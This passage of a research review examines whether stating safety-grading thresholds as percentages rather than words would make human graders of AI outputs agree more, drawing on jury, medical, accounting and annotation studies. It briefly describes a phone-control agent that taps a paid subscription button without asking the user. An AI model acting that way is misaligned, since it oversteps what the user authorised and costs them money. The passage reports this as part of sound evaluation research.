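The spread of the prices bears more directly on consistency. At 75%, the prices of people given the percentage clustered around 150 pence, the ticket's expected value, while the prices of people given the phrase were more spread out, with no such cluster. The percentage seems to have given people a common starting point. But they were given the probability, which graders have to judge for themselves, so the result hardly bears on whether a numerical threshold would help. The first row of the table is also a warning that people may not act on an exact number as the arithmetic would suggest. People who knew that a ticket had a 1% chance of winning wanted 75 pence for it on average, though its expected value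 was 2 pence and they had passed a check that they understood the procedure.

### Do people judge better in words?

If people find it hard to think in percentages, a numerical threshold could make their assessments worse. Zimmer (2013) found some evidence for this in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, a paper on experiments from the 1980s. In one experiment, people estimated how often features of a display had occurred, although they had not been told to attend to those features. Their estimates were more precise in words than in numbers. Making a verbal estimate also interfered less with the next estimate than making a numerical one did.

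In another experiment, participants judged which of two bins a series of draws was coming from, revising their opinion as the draws came in. People usually revise too little in this task. Participants who answered in words revised by close to the amount that probability theory requires, while those who answered in numbers did only slightly better than participants in earlier studies.

Zimmer also asked 24 bank clerks who dealt in foreign exchange to predict the dollar's rate against the Deutschmark four weeks ahead. Half gave a percentage change, and half answered as they would when talking to a client. The verbal forecasts were more accurate and more internally consistent. The clerks' explanations may account for the difference, since those who had to give a number considered only factors usually expressed as numbers, such as economic growth, while the others also considered matters such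 as the stability of the German government.

This doesn't contradict the climate experiment, because Zimmer measured how well individuals judged, not whether they understood one another. The same expression meant different things to different participants, so Zimmer had to find out what each person's words meant, by having them describe patterns of dots, before he could compare their answers with the correct ones. An evaluator who collected verdicts in words would also have to find out what each grader meant by them, and would rarely have time to do so.

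The bank clerk experiment is still a reason for caution. Much of the evidence in a safety evaluation is qualitative, such as a user's apparent motive or the tone of a reply. A grader who has to produce a percentage might give too much weight to what is easy to count, such as the number of steps in a set of instructions. This would make assessments worse without reducing the variation in graders' thresholds. The experiment had only 12 clerks in each group and a single exchange rate to predict, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is also a stronger reason not to ask graders to report a credence than not to give them a threshold, since a grader under a 90% rule only has to decide whether their credence is above or below 90%.

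### Applying a word to one's own case

In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) had 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin complete two tasks. In one task, participants saw an expression such as "almost certain" and coloured in a grid of 100 tiles to show the chance it described. In the other, they saw a coloured grid and chose the expression that fitted it. The values people drew for an expression tended to be more extreme than the values they used it to describe. For instance, someone might colour 95 tiles for "almost certain" but also use the phrase for a grid with 88 coloured tiles.

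Choosing a label for a given grid is closer to grading, so this is another sign that people apply a standard less strictly than they define it. The study also found that expressions in different languages did not correspond neatly. For a grid showing a 40% chance, Arabic speakers chose 15 of the 18 available expressions, while Mandarin speakers chose only 7. Translating "clearly unsafe" for graders who work in several languages may therefore change the standard. A percentage keeps its meaning better in translation. The climate experiment found that numbers made interpretations more alike across languages, which is perhaps the best evidence for using a percentage in a multilingual evaluation.

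### Paediatricians and "reasonable suspicion"

American states require doctors to report suspected child abuse, and many of their laws set the threshold at something like "reasonable suspicion". Like a grader, the doctor has to judge the case and decide whether it meets the threshold. The doctor's report, like many "unsafe" labels, leads someone else to look more closely.

For *Reasonable suspicion*, Levi and Brown (2005) sent a survey to all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 completed it. They asked the doctors to imagine a child with an injury that abuse might have caused, and to mark on a scale from 0% to 100% how likely abuse would have to be before they had reasonable suspicion.

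| Probability of abuse required | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10–35% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 25% |
| 60–70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

If all these doctors thought abuse was 55% likely in a case and followed the thresholds they gave, 60% of them would report it, and two doctors picked at random would agree 52% of the time. On the scale of the threshold model, their answers imply a threshold spread of about 0.65, compared with 0.4 for judges on reasonable doubt and about 1 for jurors. For an item one unit above the average threshold, with an assessment spread of 1, agreement would rise from about 68% to 73% if everyone followed the same numerical threshold.

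Residents (doctors still in specialist training) gave the same range of answers as experienced colleagues, and neither expertise in child abuse nor frequent reporting made a notable difference. A pilot study of 42 residents, also called *Reasonable suspicion*, had found a similarly wide spread. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold* (Levi and Whitehead, 2008) then surveyed members of an international society of child abuse specialists, whose answers also varied widely. So evaluators can't assume that practice alone will teach graders a common meaning of "clearly", particularly if nobody tells them where others set the threshold.

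This is good evidence that professionals can interpret a verbal threshold very differently. But the answers to Levi and Brown's second question cast doubt on whether the doctors would have followed a numerical one. Levi and Brown asked how high abuse would have to rank among the possible explanations for the injury. For 47% of the doctors, a rank from fifth to tenth was enough. If five explanations exclude one another, the fifth most likely can't have a probability above 20%. Yet doctors commonly gave a threshold of 50% or 60% on the first question and accepted fourth or fifth place on the second. In all, 85% gave inconsistent answers to the two questions.

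Some may have ranked the explanations by seriousness, since doctors learn to consider dangerous causes early even when they are improbable. Whatever the reason, a doctor who sincerely agrees to a 50% threshold might still report cases that are at most 20% likely to be abuse. A grader could make the same mistake by treating "this might be a violation" as "this is probably a violation". Written examples of items just above and just below the threshold would reveal this mistake sooner than the percentage would.

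In Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, Levi predicts that doctors given a ballpark figure would reach "better agreement — not perfect, but better". He compares this to a weather forecast, arguing that most people would take an umbrella if told that there was a 75% chance of rain. The comparison doesn't support his prediction, because a forecast gives a probability, whereas a number in a law would set a threshold. The prediction is still plausible because the thresholds varied so much, but neither survey tested it.

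### Accountants and "probable"

Accounting standards often state thresholds in words. For example, a company being sued may have to record a loss if it is "probable" that it will have to pay. Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American and German-speaking accountants to give probabilities for expressions from the International Accounting Standards. On average, the Americans put both "probable" and "likely" at 71%, and "remote" at 16%.

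The Americans' standard deviations ranged from about 10 percentage points for "reasonable assurance" to 24 for "no longer probable". Expressions for probabilities above 50% had an average standard deviation of 14 points. If that figure also holds for "probable", about a third of the accountants would record a loss they all considered 65% likely, and two accountants picked at random would agree on whether to record it 56% of the time. The equivalent threshold spread is about 0.4, about the same as for judges on reasonable doubt. In both professions, training seems to have narrowed the meaning of a standard without making it uniform. The real spread may be a little wider, because Doupnik and Richter removed accountants who gave an expression a lower probability than its opposite.

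Accountants disagreed more about negative expressions such as "not probable", whose standard deviations averaged 21 points. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) criticise the climate panel's use of negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. Graders' thresholds may therefore vary more under a harm policy of passing an output if a violation is "unlikely" than under one of failing it if a violation is "likely".

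Doupnik and Richter gave some of the German speakers the English expressions and others a German version, to separate the effect of culture from that of translation. Those who read the English gave significantly different probabilities from the Americans for 9 of 16 expressions, and lower ones for seven of those nine. Their command of English made no difference, and nationality hardly mattered among Germans, Austrians and Swiss. Translation also changed the meaning of some expressions, though less often. Two groups of graders could read identical instructions, understand every word, and still apply different average thresholds. Pooling their verdicts would make this difference look like random disagreement, but comparing how often each group marks the same items "unsafe" would reveal it.

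The accountants assigned numbers to expressions but did not decide any cases, so their answers show how much thresholds differ but not how a stated percentage would affect decisions. The answers suggest that a number is more likely to help graders who differ in language or training than graders who share both.

### Radiologists and stated probabilities of cancer

Radiologists who read breast scans use BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, which sorts findings into categories that combine a phrase with a probability of cancer. Category 3, "probably benign", covers probabilities up to 2%. Category 4, "suspicious", covers those above 2% and below 95%. BI-RADS divides this category into low suspicion (4A, up to 10%), moderate suspicion (4B, up to 50%) and high suspicion (4C). Category 5 covers probabilities of 95% and above. Unlike the climate panel's readers, radiologists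 apply these ranges to their own assessments. They also know the exact cutoffs, unlike the accountants and paediatricians.

Radiologists who know the borders can still disagree about a scan. Suppose, in the threshold model, that the median radiologist thinks a lump is 20% likely to be cancer, the assessment spread is 0.5, and everyone applies the borders perfectly, so the threshold spread is zero. About 76% will choose 4B, 18% will choose 4A and 5% will choose 4C, so two radiologists will pick the same category only 62% of the time.

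The disagreement does little harm here, because the system recommends a biopsy for everything in categories 4 and 5. More than 99% of these radiologists would recommend one, and two of them would agree about it 98% of the time. Splitting a scale into more categories creates more borders for people to disagree across, but a disagreement affects the patient only if it changes the treatment. An evaluator who asks graders for several bands of certainty should similarly measure agreement on the final safe-or-unsafe verdict as well as on the bands.

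BI-RADS shows that a profession can build numerical thresholds into routine work on high-stakes cases. It can't show that numbers are better than words, since radiologists get both. A biopsy reveals whether a lump was cancer, so a clinic can check whether 10% to 50% of its 4B cases turn out to be malignant and correct radiologists who are too confident. Graders' safe-or-unsafe labels get no such check unless the evaluators have experts rule on a sample of items.

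### Outrage, punishment and dollars

One well-known experiment might seem to show that numbers make people less consistent. American juries can order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it, on top of compensation for the victim. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) investigated why these awards are so unpredictable. Exxon paid for the study, but the three state that the company is not responsible for their analysis or conclusions.

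Sunstein and colleagues recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten cases, from a set of 28 that included different versions of the same case. In each, a customer had sued a firm over an injury and had already won $200,000 in compensation. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and another rated how severely the firm should be punished. A third group named a sum in dollars. The researchers then drew random groups of 12 responses to each case, treated the median response as a jury's verdict, and measured how well one set of juries predicted another.

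| Response | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0–6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0–6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

People thus largely agreed about which firms deserved more punishment, but not about how to convert punishment into dollars. In the case of Joan, a plaintiff whose serious injury involved a large firm, the typical jury's award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated awards ranged from $500,000 to $15 million. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical version of the study, describes such results as typical of judgements on scales with no upper limit.

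A dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and jurors have no standard for which sum corresponds to "severe". Psychologists who ask people to rate the brightness of lights on an open-ended scale often fix a reference point, called a modulus, for example by telling everyone to call a certain light 10. Jurors have no modulus, so each has to invent one. Two jurors can feel the same outrage but name very different sums because one thinks in hundreds of thousands of dollars and the other in tens of millions.

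As Kagehiro noted, a percentage scale has two known ends. The figures in between also have a common meaning, because people who are 90% sure of many things should be right about nine-tenths of them. Graders may be bad at estimating probabilities, but they don't each have to decide what 90% means. The jurors also had to produce a number themselves, while graders who apply a numerical threshold are given one. The erratic awards are therefore no argument against using percentages in a harm policy.

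The ratings of outrage and punishment also don't show that verbal standards work, because they were numbers on a scale with labelled ends and measured severity rather than certainty. They do give some support to severity scales with a fixed top and bottom, but less than the correlations suggest. A correlation shows whether juries put the cases in the same order, not whether they gave the same scores. Two juries could rank 28 cases identically while one scored every case a point higher, and a severity cut-off of 4 would then produce different verdicts. Sunstein and colleagues found more agreement about the ranking than about the scores.

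Taking the median of 12 responses also hides most of the disagreement between individuals. A standard formula for the reliability of averages, which is only approximate for medians, implies that two individual jurors' ratings of punishment correlated at about 0.4. Two panels of three, a common number of graders for one item, would correlate at about 0.67, well below the 0.89 for juries of 12.

Participants in the experiment judged one case before they had seen any others, and people who see a case on its own tend to place it towards the middle of a bounded scale. The same may be true of probabilities, since readers of the climate panel's sentences also gave estimates too close to 50%. If graders' credences move towards the middle when they see one item at a time, then under a 90% threshold they will pass violations that they would have failed after comparing them with a few milder items.

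## Experiments that changed what annotators of harmful text were told

No published experiment seems to have compared verbal and numerical standards for graders of AI outputs. The nearest evidence comes mostly from research on hate speech, in which annotators label social media posts much as graders label outputs. Researchers have given some annotators a short definition, given others detailed rules for difficult cases, or changed how the screen presents the questions. These experiments did not vary how sure annotators had to be before applying a label, but they show which kinds of instruction affect agreement and which only change how often annotators use a label.

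### Short definitions

In 2016, Twitter's rules banned users from promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of their race, religion or similar characteristics. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested whether seeing this rule made people agree more. Of the 56 participants, 25 saw the rule at the start and again above every tweet, and 31 saw no definition. They all judged 20 German tweets about refugees, saying whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

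People who saw Twitter's rule wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets on average, compared with 17.6% for people who didn't. They gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned 96% of the time, so they seem to have accepted Twitter's view that hateful tweets should be removed. They called fewer of the tweets hate speech than the other group did (32.6% against 40.3%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

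Agreement stayed very low. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, below the minimum of 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends, and it was not consistently higher among annotators who were shown the rule. Six of the researchers, working in pairs, had earlier labelled a larger set of tweets. Their alpha was only 0.38, even though they knew the published definitions of hate speech.

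The higher ban rate probably reduced raw agreement on whether to ban a tweet. If alpha was 0.2 in both groups, two people without the definition would have agreed 77% of the time, and two people with it only 65% of the time, because matches are more common when nearly everyone says "no". The definition therefore changed verdicts without increasing agreement, much as percentages did with mock jurors. It also hardly changed which tweets seemed worse than others, since the share of participants who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. But with only 20 tweets, Ross and colleagues could have missed a modest gain in agreement.

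*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate online comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of them read a note that defined extremely offensive language as profanity or "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" that someone uses to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness. The published results do not compare agreement between the two halves, so they don't show whether the definition made ratings more consistent. Within each region, reliability was between 0.09 and 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

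The only reported effect of the definition is on differences between regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same participants, measured these differences with an F statistic, which rises as the regions' average ratings move further apart relative to the other variation in the data. The F statistic was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. If the other variation was the same in both halves, the definition reduced the differences between regions by about a fifth.

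Such a reduction would barely affect agreement between two randomly chosen participants, because region accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country for another 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. Some people gave consistently higher ratings than others, either because they found more comments offensive or because they used the scale differently. The definition may also have narrowed these individual differences, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

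The note may not have narrowed the differences between participants much, because it defined only the top of the scale and left them to decide where the other four points lay. It also explained one vague phrase with others, and people who disagree about "extremely offensive" may well disagree about "strongly impolite" too.

### Detailed rules

Annotators agreed far more when they had rules for particular kinds of post. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers chose posts that had split three earlier annotators two to one, so most were hard cases.

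The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. The table gives average pairwise agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

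| Instruction | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them, so Röttger and colleagues think people with the short definition still mostly applied their own views.

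Little of the gain from detailed rules comes from one verdict becoming more common. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement to be expected by chance:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

This comes to 67% for the first group, 68% for the group with the short definition and 71% for the group with detailed rules. The rarer label was therefore about a fifth of the verdicts in the first two groups and slightly less in the third. The detailed rules made the verdicts only a little more lopsided, and nearly all of the 21-point gain came from annotators choosing the same posts.

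Unlike the annotators given the short definition, those given the detailed rules were also told that the researchers wanted objective judgements and that they should try to disregard their own feelings. This instruction may have produced some of the gain in agreement, though it seems unlikely to have produced most of it, because it didn't help annotators decide what counts as hateful. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines, and it measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they applied the guidelines correctly.

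More recent work suggests that detailed rules don't always produce this much agreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco, a technology company, wrote a long document for each category of harm. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes required elements, exceptions and worked examples. Four people used the documents to label 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI models.

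Berlin and Swanda report how often three of these annotators were not unanimous about whether a conversation showed harmful intent. Pairwise agreement can be calculated from these figures, because when three people choose between two labels and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agrees.

| Category | Not unanimous, people | Pairwise agreement, people | Not unanimous, AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
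| Hate speech | 2.3% | 98% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 97% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 80% | 8.4% |

Agreement on hate speech and harassment is inflated if few of the conversations belonged to those categories. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so annotators could agree on most items by saying "no". Non-violent crime is harder to judge because it ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs.

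Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the AI models, and found two recurring mistakes. Some annotators marked a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, but not also as non-violent crime. Others flagged anything that looked harmful on the surface, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, although the rules required more. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such long rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

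That explanation is plausible, but nobody in their experiment worked from a short definition, so the experiment can't show whether the long one helped or hurt. Röttger and colleagues' annotators had to apply detailed rules for only one category, and did so well. The number of categories a person has to keep track of may matter as much as the length of the rules.

Two studies have compared short and detailed instructions for AI models that act as judges. Berlin and Swanda found that replacing a paragraph of instructions with the full document reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave three AI judges either a generic safety prompt, a general specification of the relevant harm category, or rules written for the particular user request.

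| Instruction to AI judges | Kappa between pairs of judges |
|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| Specification of the harm category | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| Rules for the particular request | 0.83 to 0.86 |

Röttger and colleagues found a similar pattern among people. A general definition changed little, while rules for the specific case changed a lot. The specific rules also brought the AI judges closer to human verdicts on 236 responses. The most accurate judge matched people on 87.3% of them with the generic prompt, 86.9% with the category specification and 95.3% with the specific rules. That same model had written the rules, however. An AI judge can also reread thousands of characters of rules for every item, which few human graders would do, so these results are a better guide to what good rules contain than to how well people would follow them.

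Many existing guidelines are far less detailed than this. *Thomson* (2026), which recommends a procedure for expert annotation, cites an analysis in which 77% of human evaluation guidelines from major language technology conferences had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear rating scale or no guidance on edge cases.

### Rules that lead people to the wrong answer

People who follow detailed rules can also follow bad ones. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of AI responses. Each pair has a reference label for the better response and a rubric, in this case a list of yes-or-no checks. Experts wrote each rubric after reading only the user's request, so that the responses could not influence it.

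In a small side study, two people with experience evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics that Google's Gemini had written. A Gemini model also judged the pairs with both sets of rubrics.

| Judge | Matched the reference, expert rubrics | Matched the reference, Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

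Random guessing would give 50%. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points around 92% and about 10 points around 61%, so luck in the choice of pairs can't explain the 31-point difference. Even a study this small is good evidence that the content of the rules made a large difference for these two people.

The experiment can't show how much the content of rules matters to graders in general, because it had only two. Both graders used both kinds of rubric, so they may have remembered some pairs from the first round. Neither judged the pairs without a rubric, so the gap could mean that the experts' rubrics helped them, that Gemini's misled them, or both.

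The study also doesn't measure how often the two people agreed with each other. If each matched the reference on 61% of the pairs with the Gemini rubrics, they could have agreed on anywhere from 22% of the pairs, if they never made the same mistake, to 100%, if they always did. With the expert rubrics, 92% accuracy means they agreed on at least 84%. Agreement could therefore have been higher with the Gemini rubrics, even though accuracy was lower.

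Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a rubric can cause such mistakes. A user asks for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The expert rubric requires a refusal, while the model-written rubric checks for the details the user wanted. Anyone who follows the model-written rubric will therefore prefer the harmful response. But only 7% of the benchmark concerns safety, which would be about seven of the 100 pairs, so the side study provides almost no evidence about human safety grading.

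### Changing the screen but not the rules

Labels can also change when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each.

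| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

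The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts. Annotators used each label least when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the labels together made them think harder about the distinction. In three of four comparisons, annotators also used a label less when they considered it second. An earlier experiment described in the paper found a larger order effect, with 46.6% of tweets labelled as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

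The effect on agreement is less clear, because the paper doesn't report how often people with the same layout agreed. It compares each tweet's most common label in one layout with its most common label in another. Krippendorff's alpha for these comparisons ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Two groups using the same layout would probably have shown much of this disagreement too, since each group's label for a tweet depended on just three people.

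Part of the pattern does suggest that the layouts themselves affected the labels. For offensive language, the single-screen layout agreed less with each of the other layouts (alpha of 0.63 to 0.66) than they did with one another (0.70 to 0.74). For hate speech, the layout that left it until the second pass likewise agreed less with the others. Kern and colleagues think that tired or bored annotators may have worked less carefully by the second pass.

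Another change of format lets annotators mark hard cases as uncertain. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) had five people label each input as safe, unsafe or uncertain, separately under three criteria. It then compared the majority label with its own automated labels, leaving out every input that most people called uncertain. This is a reasonable way to test an automated label on cases that people can decide, but an evaluator who reported agreement this way could raise the figure by encouraging graders to answer "uncertain". With a numerical threshold, graders must give a verdict even on the cases they would otherwise mark uncertain.

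### Where a percentage fits

A numerical threshold is most similar in form to a short definition. Both are a single general sentence that applies to every item and leaves the grader to decide individual cases. "Clearly means at least 90% sure", for example, defines "clearly" but includes no rulings on particular outputs, which seem to be what made detailed rules effective.

The short definitions in these experiments replaced one vague word with another, such as "hateful" with "abusive", and people could keep their own views while appearing to follow the instructions. A percentage is harder to reinterpret, as long as the instruction names the claim it applies to. The failure of short definitions to raise agreement therefore suggests that percentages might fail too, but it isn't a direct test of them.

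Like a change of layout, a threshold can also alter how often graders say "unsafe" without changing what the word means. The similarity would be greater if evaluators asked graders to enter their credence before each verdict, because Kern and colleagues' results suggest that an extra question on the screen can shift the labels by itself.

Some numbers in annotation guidelines measure severity rather than how certain an annotator must be. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators scored AI responses from 1 to 10, with 7 or 8 for "clearly unsafe assistance" that lacked full operational detail and 9 or 10 for detailed, usable help. This scale ties the word "clearly" to a level of severity.

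The threshold model can be used to estimate roughly how much adding a percentage to a short definition could raise agreement. The jury experiments and surveys suggested an assessment spread of about 1.45 for lay people and a threshold spread of about 1. Differences in threshold would then make up about a third of the total variance between people, since $1^2/(1^2 + 1.45^2) \approx 0.32$. If this also held for Röttger and colleagues' group with the short definition, and a percentage had given all 20 people exactly the same threshold, their agreement would have risen from 72.5% to about 74%, and kappa from 0.15 to about 0.20. Even if thresholds had accounted for half of the variance, agreement would have reached only about 76%, compared with 94% under the detailed rules.

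The spreads in this estimate come from people judging lawsuits and crimes, so thresholds could account for a different share of the disagreement about hate speech or AI outputs. But a percentage could match the detailed rules only if thresholds accounted for nearly all of that disagreement.

Evaluators could use both detailed rules and a percentage threshold. A percentage might help more once the rules have settled what counts as unsafe, since graders' assessments would then be closer. But there is less disagreement left to reduce by then. Röttger and colleagues' annotators disagreed only 6% of the time once they had detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda's annotators still disagreed about non-violent crime 20% of the time, but a percentage would not obviously have corrected their two recurring mistakes, which were filing conversations under the wrong category and skipping a required element of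 the definition. Someone who makes either mistake may already feel more than 90% sure.

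## What labelled safety datasets show about the disagreement that remains

Teams that publish safety datasets often have two people grade the same sample and report how well they agreed. Their rubrics set the standard in words, so these figures show how consistently people grade without a percentage threshold. Adding one could remove only the remaining disagreement that comes from graders using different thresholds.

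### Agreement under verbal rubrics

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI agents that operate a smartphone do at a risky moment. In one test, the user has asked for a song, but downloading it requires a paid subscription. A safe agent stops and asks the user, while an unsafe one taps the subscription button. An agent may also tap somewhere irrelevant, which does the user no harm but doesn't show good judgement.

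Two product-operations professionals sorted the agents' outputs into these three classes. Neither knew which model had produced an output or how the other had labelled it. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs (kappa 0.78) and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75). The threshold model predicts a larger drop on borderline items, but this result is only weak evidence against it, because with 40 items the margin of error is about 11 points either way. An output can also be borderline for reasons that don't make people doubt its safety, such as a tap that lands just beside the right button.

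Savoldi and colleagues used the word "clearly" in their rubric for speech models, which defined a controversial reply as "neither fully benign nor clearly harmful". Their graders reached an AC1 of 0.65 when choosing between safe, controversial and unsafe, and 0.78 after the researchers merged the last two labels. For any plausible mix of labels, this means about half of the disagreements were over whether a reply was controversial or unsafe.

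Savoldi and colleagues also called a reply controversial if its safety depended on context, such as advice on using a weapon that is legal in some countries and illegal in others. A grader can be certain that a reply is of this kind, so a percentage threshold might not settle how to grade it.

Merging the labels raised AC1 more for French, from 0.66 to 0.96, than for Italian, from 0.79 to 0.84. The French score of 0.96 means the two graders almost never disagreed about whether a reply was safe. Each language had a different pair of graders and only 50 replies, so the difference may have nothing to do with language.

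The highest agreement comes from an audit of how models respond to harmful requests written partly in Chinese or Spanish. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had two people decide whether each response gave operationally useful help with the request. The two agreed on 182 of 183 responses (kappa 0.963).

| Sample | Items | Labels | Coefficient |
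|---|---|---|---|
| Phone agents, representative outputs | 158 | 3 | kappa 0.78 |
| Phone agents, borderline outputs | 40 | 3 | kappa 0.75 |
| Speech models | 250 | 3 | AC1 0.65 |
| Speech models, two labels merged | 250 | 2 | AC1 0.78 |
| Multilingual refusal audit | 183 | 2 | kappa 0.96 |

### Why these figures cannot be ranked

The refusal audit's high kappa in the table may reflect an easy sample rather than a better rubric or better graders. Its sample of 185 responses included 164 refusals, and few people would call a plain refusal unsafe. Both graders found useful help in only 14 responses, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.85 to 1.00. Zhou and colleagues also left out two responses that a grader had marked "uncertain". Counting both as disagreements would lower kappa to about 0.89.

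The phone graders could flag an output as ambiguous, but they still had to label it, and their label counted. Savoldi and colleagues' graders could call a doubtful reply controversial. Each of the three teams therefore treated the hardest items differently.

Kappa also depends on how often graders use each label. Chance agreement was about 37% for the representative phone outputs and 85% for the refusal audit. If the audit's graders had agreed on 86.1% of responses, as the phone graders did, but kept the same mix of labels, their kappa would have been only about 0.05. Savoldi and colleagues reported AC1, which adjusts for chance differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

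Which items the researchers select may matter most of all. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, began with 5,219 AI-generated images that trained experts had already graded, five to an image. They picked 1,000 for closer study, favouring images on which the experts had split. The published counts show how much this choice affects agreement on whether an image is unsafe:

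| Images | Pairwise agreement among experts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,219 | 90% | 0.79 |
| The 1,000 selected | 71% | 0.29 |

The experts, their training and their verdicts were the same in both rows. An evaluator who tested a verbal standard on one batch and a percentage on another could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the instruction.

### How fine a scale people can use

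Anyone who writes a standard as a percentage assumes that people can tell nearby points on a 100-point scale apart. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *SafeAtlas-VL*, using a model that scores images, requests and responses for risk from 0 to 100.

Wang and colleagues made the training labels by running three existing safety models on each request and response. One model can give three verdicts and the other two can give two each, so there are 12 possible combinations. They grouped these into five levels, according to how often items with each combination were unsafe in data that already had labels. At the lowest level, all three models classified the item as safe, and at the highest, all three classified it as unsafe. The new model estimates the probability of each level, and its score is the average level, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The score therefore reflects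 both how unsafe an item is and how far the automated judges agree.

Five people then compared 600 pairs of items and either chose the riskier one or called a tie.

| Gap between the two scores | Same order as the model | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
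| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The 34.4% in the top row is below 50% only because people could call a tie. When they chose an item, their choice matched the model's order 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When the gap was at least 15 points, they nearly always ordered the items as the model did.

If an evaluator sets a cut-off at 50, items scoring 48 and 52 get different verdicts even though people can hardly tell which is riskier. Any cut-off separates some similar items, so this is not a reason to avoid having one, but it does suggest that setting the cut-off at 52 instead of 50 means little. The same may be true of choosing an 85% threshold over a 90% one, although these people compared two items and did not have to produce a number.

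Even with only five levels, human judgements often differed from the dataset's labels. When people assigned levels to another 600 items, the most common human answer matched the dataset's label for 52.5% of them and came within one level for 83.8%.

### Do people repeat their own ratings?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 683 such pairs. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or one in five.

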